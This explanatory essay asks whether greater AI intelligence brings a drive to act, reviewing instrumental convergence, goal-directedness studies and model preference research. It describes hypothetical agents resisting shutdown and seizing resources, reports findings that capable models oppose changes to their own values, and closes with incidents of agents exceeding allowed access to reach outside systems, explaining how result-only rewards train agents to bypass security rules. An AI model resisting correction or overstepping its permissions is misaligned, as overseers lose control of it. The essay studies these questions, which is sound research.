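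Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant disagree with Hume. They think a fully rational being would recognise some goals as worth pursuing, and that this recognition could move it to act. Even if they are right about rationality, Bostrom's thesis could still hold, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which a machine could have without any moral insight. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require moral insight either, since its reward can be anything.

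The orthogonality thesis settles less of this question than people on either side sometimes assume. According to the thesis, intelligence does not determine which goal a system has, but every intelligent system could still have some goal. The thesis is also about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce.

### Intelligence without ambition

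In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and have children, but it does not create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

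LeCun and Zador give a good argument against assuming that a machine would have a primate's ambitions. The argument is weaker for language models, which learn from text by people who have a survival instinct. A model that learns to continue stories about people pleading for their lives may also learn to produce such pleas for itself. The argument also does not cover a machine that protects itself only because it needs to keep running to finish a job.

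In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to develop dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever goal people give them. They do not think an intelligent system has to be an agent, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it.

The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Training would reward a Scientist AI only for accurate probabilities, whereas it rewards an ordinary agent for what happens after it acts. The Scientist AI's training problem has a single best solution, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it.

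Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose, the forecast may discourage the candidate's voters and so come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no effect. They also want to set its training objective independently of real-world interactions. These precautions are sensible, but they show that a system may develop a goal even if it isn't given one. The proposal was a research plan, so it shows how intelligence might exist without a drive to act, but it doesn't show that anyone had built a highly capable system of this kind.

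### What speed and stored data would add

The case that intelligence brings no drive to act is strongest if intelligence is speed. A chess engine on a computer a million times faster would return its move sooner and then wait. If a system has no tendency to act unprompted, running it faster will not give it one. Speed can make an existing drive more dangerous, because people have less time to intervene, but the drive must come from something other than speed.

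The case is nearly as strong for stored data. An encyclopedia can describe every motive people have had without having any of them. But a language model also generates text, and what it has learned about motives affects what it generates. With a suitable prompt, it can produce the plans of an ambitious politician or a frightened prisoner. If it has tools to carry out those plans, describing a motive differs little from acting on it. On the data account, then, a model could imitate a drive, but knowing more would not by itself make it start doing so.

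### Omohundro's basic drives

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced goal-seeking system would try to improve itself, protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goals unchanged, unless its designers counteracted these drives. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. It would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't play, and it would try to get extra computers, because they would help it play better.

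Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental ones. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. His example answers LeCun and Zador, because the robot would need no survival instinct to protect itself.

Instrumental convergence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of instrumental convergence for agents that always choose optimally. Suppose an agent can reach one final outcome by switching off and nine others by staying on. If its goal is a random ranking of all ten, reaching the top-ranked outcome requires staying on in 90% of cases. With 99 outcomes available by staying on, the share would be 99%.

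The theorem is sound, but training does not choose goals at random, and no real system chooses optimally. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, yet it has never resisted being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot would resist because it understands that it runs on a computer people can switch off, and it can do something about it. Instrumental convergence therefore gives a goal-directed system a reason to seek power only if the system knows enough about the world to see how power would help and has some way of getting it.

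### Long tasks and wanting

Soares (2023) argued for a closer link between ability and drive in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Some people thought that language models had turned out not to want much, contrary to earlier warnings about agents. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, such as large and novel feats of engineering, and that the two facts were connected.

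He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, which requires no feelings. A system wants an outcome if it keeps producing it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender does not want to blend apples. But if somebody filled a blender with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would reasonably begin to say it had a goal.

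Long projects run into unexpected problems, so finishing one takes skill at getting around obstacles and back on course. In the same post, Soares concludes that imagining an AI succeeding at such projects without wanting more means imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". He admits that the point seems almost tautological to him.

If wanting means steering past obstacles, then an AI that steers past obstacles wants things by definition. We can't infer from this whether it would start a project nobody requested, or keep the same goal from one project to the next. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the post that more powerful systems probably will want more in this sense, but that Soares overstates the connection. Soares had given long books with plenty of foreshadowing as a hard case. Christiano pointed out that an author can decide on the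 ending first, write it down and then add hints.

Another objection is that the wanting may belong to a larger system than the model. Suppose a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the best next step towards some outcome, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Together they would steer past obstacles, though the model alone would answer equally well if the next prompt concerned the opposite outcome. This makes the system easier to redirect, but it doesn't protect anyone who is in the way of the outcome the system is currently pursuing.

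Models can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023, and they get around obstacles along the way, as Soares expected. But they start because a person gives them a task, so his argument has held up better for goal-directedness than for acting unprompted.

### Curiosity and motivated thought

Intelligence and drive look more closely linked if intelligence is the making of new connections. A mind cannot try every combination of ideas, so it has to choose which to explore. Byrnes argues that this choice needs motivation. He thinks people come up with new ideas partly because they pursue thoughts that seem promising or exciting and drop the others. A system that only imitated what people had already written would lack this guidance when it reached a question nobody had answered.

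The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned curiosity into a formula. From the early 1990s, he designed agents that reward themselves for learning. In a later version, the reward is the progress an agent makes in compressing what it has observed:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

A pattern is what makes compression possible. The digits 1212121212 take less space once somebody notices that "12" repeats. The figures below are invented.

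| What the agent watches | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random static | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern it can learn | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

An agent rewarded for learning new patterns gains nothing from a blank screen, which it already understands, or from static, which nobody can compress. It chooses whatever it can currently learn most from. Once it has learned the pattern, the reward stops and it moves on to something new. This is close to a drive for making connections, since a shared pattern lets an agent describe two sets of observations more briefly together than separately.

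Curiosity can make a program act without any outside goal. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including many Atari games, and rewarded them only for encountering things they failed to predict. The agents often learned to play well, probably because dying returned them to a familiar opening screen. Unlike Schmidhuber's formula, this simpler reward also counted random noise, so in one maze agents could get stuck at a television that showed random pictures.

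### From choosing a thought to acting in the world

The argument that connection-making brings a drive to act has four steps:

1. A mind that makes new connections must choose what to think about.
2. To choose well, it needs a standard for what is promising.
3. That standard works like a goal for its thoughts.
4. A mind with such a goal will act in the world to advance it.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth does not follow. Thousands of times per move, AlphaZero uses learned estimates of which lines of play are promising to choose which one to examine next, yet it has never acted outside the game. Such a preference among thoughts can become a drive to act only if the system's options include actions in the world, it can predict that those actions would help, and its training makes it likely to take them.

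Bengio and colleagues claim that even choosing scientific experiments does not require an agent, because a predictor's probabilities are enough. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both give a positive result a 90% probability, the experiment provides no information about which is true. If one gives it 90% and the other 10%, the experiment provides about 0.53 bits on average. A program can rank experiments this way and print the list, and scientists can decide whether to run any.

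Byrnes could reply that someone must first think of the theories and experiments, which is the difficult part. That is right, and a system good enough to think of them may well need learned preferences about what to think. But those preferences could still apply only to thoughts. Swanson, for instance, proposed fish oil for Raynaud's disease but left the trial to others.

Intelligence and a drive to act would be harder to keep separate in practice than in principle. A system that learns from its experiments has a use for more experiments, faster computers and freedom from interruption. If its developers train it on whether the whole project succeeds, they reward any action that helps. Making new connections is therefore more likely than speed or stored data to give a system a motive to act, but it does not make action inevitable. Gwern's daydreaming loop, for example, would think unprompted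 only because a programmer had written it to return to step 1.

### Why tools become agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid these dangers by building tools instead of agents. A navigation app is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and leaves the driving to a person.

Gwern answered in a 2016 essay that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that waiting for human approval slows a program down. If a program takes one second per step and a person takes a minute to approve each one, 1,000 steps take 17 hours instead of 17 minutes. A company that lets the program act without approval will outcompete one that does not.

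His second reason is that agents can become more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop thinking will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever people provide. AlphaZero supports this point, since it produced its own training games.

The first argument has proved largely correct. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on building generalist agents, and regard this as the danger. But the argument is about what people will build. If companies add initiative to AI systems because customers pay for it, intelligence and a drive to act will be sold together even though neither produces the other. Regulation or a change in demand could then separate them, although with some loss of speed.

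### Measuring goal-directedness

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with a simple formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means a model makes full use of its abilities, however modest they are, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

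In one of the researchers' tasks, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Suppose that random choice gives an average tower of 15 cm, and that the researchers calculate the model could reach 16.8 cm, based on how accurately it measures a single block when that is its only job. If it reaches 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67.

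Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring.

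Greater ability did not always come with greater goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its goal-directedness score was low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed below its full ability.

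This is good evidence against the view that greater intelligence automatically brings greater effort, but it has limits. The models date from before April 2025, and all the tasks involved blocks. A model might do badly on the larger task because it is poor at combining skills, and some models may have learned to keep their answers short. Most importantly, Everitt and colleagues measured pursuit of the goal in the prompt, which does not show whether a model has goals of its own.

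Later work has looked for the same distinction inside models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent kept to its goal when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder, but that irrelevant cues resembling a goal could affect it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied an agent moving around a grid described in text, and found that it could choose a poor move even when its internal activations contained the information it needed.

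### Whether models have preferences of their own

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences that nobody gave them on purpose. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

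chance of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ (phi) turns the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* and each variance is 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. One measure of coherence is how often a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in 25% of triples, but the most capable models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their most valued outcome more than 60% of the time.

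Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them power without force, but this preference did not increase with ability, and more capable models more strongly opposed coercive power. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, which resembles Omohundro's drive to keep one's goals unchanged. However, the models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the results do not show models actively resisting changes.

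Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether such preferences motivate anything. They confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in half the prompts and low in the other half. Other models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

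| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The models could have done better work, because the appeal for effort improved it. This is strong evidence that a model can rank outcomes coherently without having a drive to bring about the ones it prefers. The models probably did not treat the sponsor as fictional, because the harmful outcomes did affect their work. Developers probably train models to avoid such outcomes, so consequences may affect a model's work mainly where training has connected the two.

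A questionnaire is also an artificial test. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that models' stated preferences often differ from their behavior, as people's do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work of the same length. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium, although developers have good reason to want models that do tedious work.

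Coherence rose with ability here too, but partly because some weaker models usually chose by position, favoring either the first option or the second. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong bias of this kind, the correlation between ability and contradictory choices weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions from the website Quora. For professional tasks, the remaining correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

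They also gave models "free time", which comes closest to testing whether models act unprompted. When asked to write whatever they liked, the models produced contemplative essays 336 times out of 400, often about memory or attention. When given a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used the tools more and covered more topics.

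This could mean that more capable models have more initiative, but weaker models often got confused by the tools and gave up, so ability may explain much of the trend. A prompt also told every model that it had free time, so the experiment does not show whether models would begin anything without such an invitation. None of the activities Wang and colleagues describe looks like an attempt to gain power.

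### Whether mistakes reveal a hidden goal

If a system had a strong drive towards the wrong outcome, its failures should point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct setting for a heater is 20 degrees. A program that always chooses 22 has an error of 2² = 4, all of it from bias. A program that chooses 18 or 22 equally often also has an error of 4, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

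Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, even among attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance, but averaging is rarely possible when an agent's actions cannot be undone.

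Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The finding counts against the idea that models become single-minded as they become more intelligent. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If a better model cuts bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its answers vary less, yet its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

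The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives were not seriously wrong for them. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. A wrong answer in a physics exam is weak evidence about what an agent would do if given a month and a computer.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents went well beyond what people had asked or allowed them to do, in some cases reaching computer systems outside their test environment. The agents were generally working on an assigned task at the time.

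These incidents are better evidence of goal-directedness than of a drive to act unprompted. They also fit Omohundro's argument, since access to more systems is useful for many tasks. It is harder to tell whether the agents went too far because they had become more capable or because developers had trained them to persist.

Ability is clearly part of the explanation, because an agent that cannot break into a system will not do so. The two causes are also hard to separate in the data. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence and adaptability as abilities that long tasks depend on. Scores on its simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on a benchmark of real software problems. If such a close link is typical, developers who select models for success on long tasks will usually get more adaptable models too.

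But ability alone does not explain why an agent does something forbidden. A locksmith can open most front doors but leaves them shut. Reinforcement learning suggests one reason an agent might use its ability anyway. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and meets a barrier each time. In 90 attempts it stops and gets no reward, while in the other 10 it finds a way round, succeeds and is rewarded. Training then makes the model more likely to get round barriers. If the evaluator checks only the final result, it gives the same reward for getting round a software bug as for getting round a security rule.

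Training for persistence is therefore the more likely source of the tendency, with ability determining how far it goes. One could test this by training two copies of a model to the same level of skill, rewarding one for finishing tasks by any means and the other for stopping at barriers to ask. If both crossed barriers they were forbidden to cross equally often, ability would be the better explanation. If only the first did, developers could make systems more intelligent without making them more likely to break rules, but would have to accept that some tasks go unfinished.
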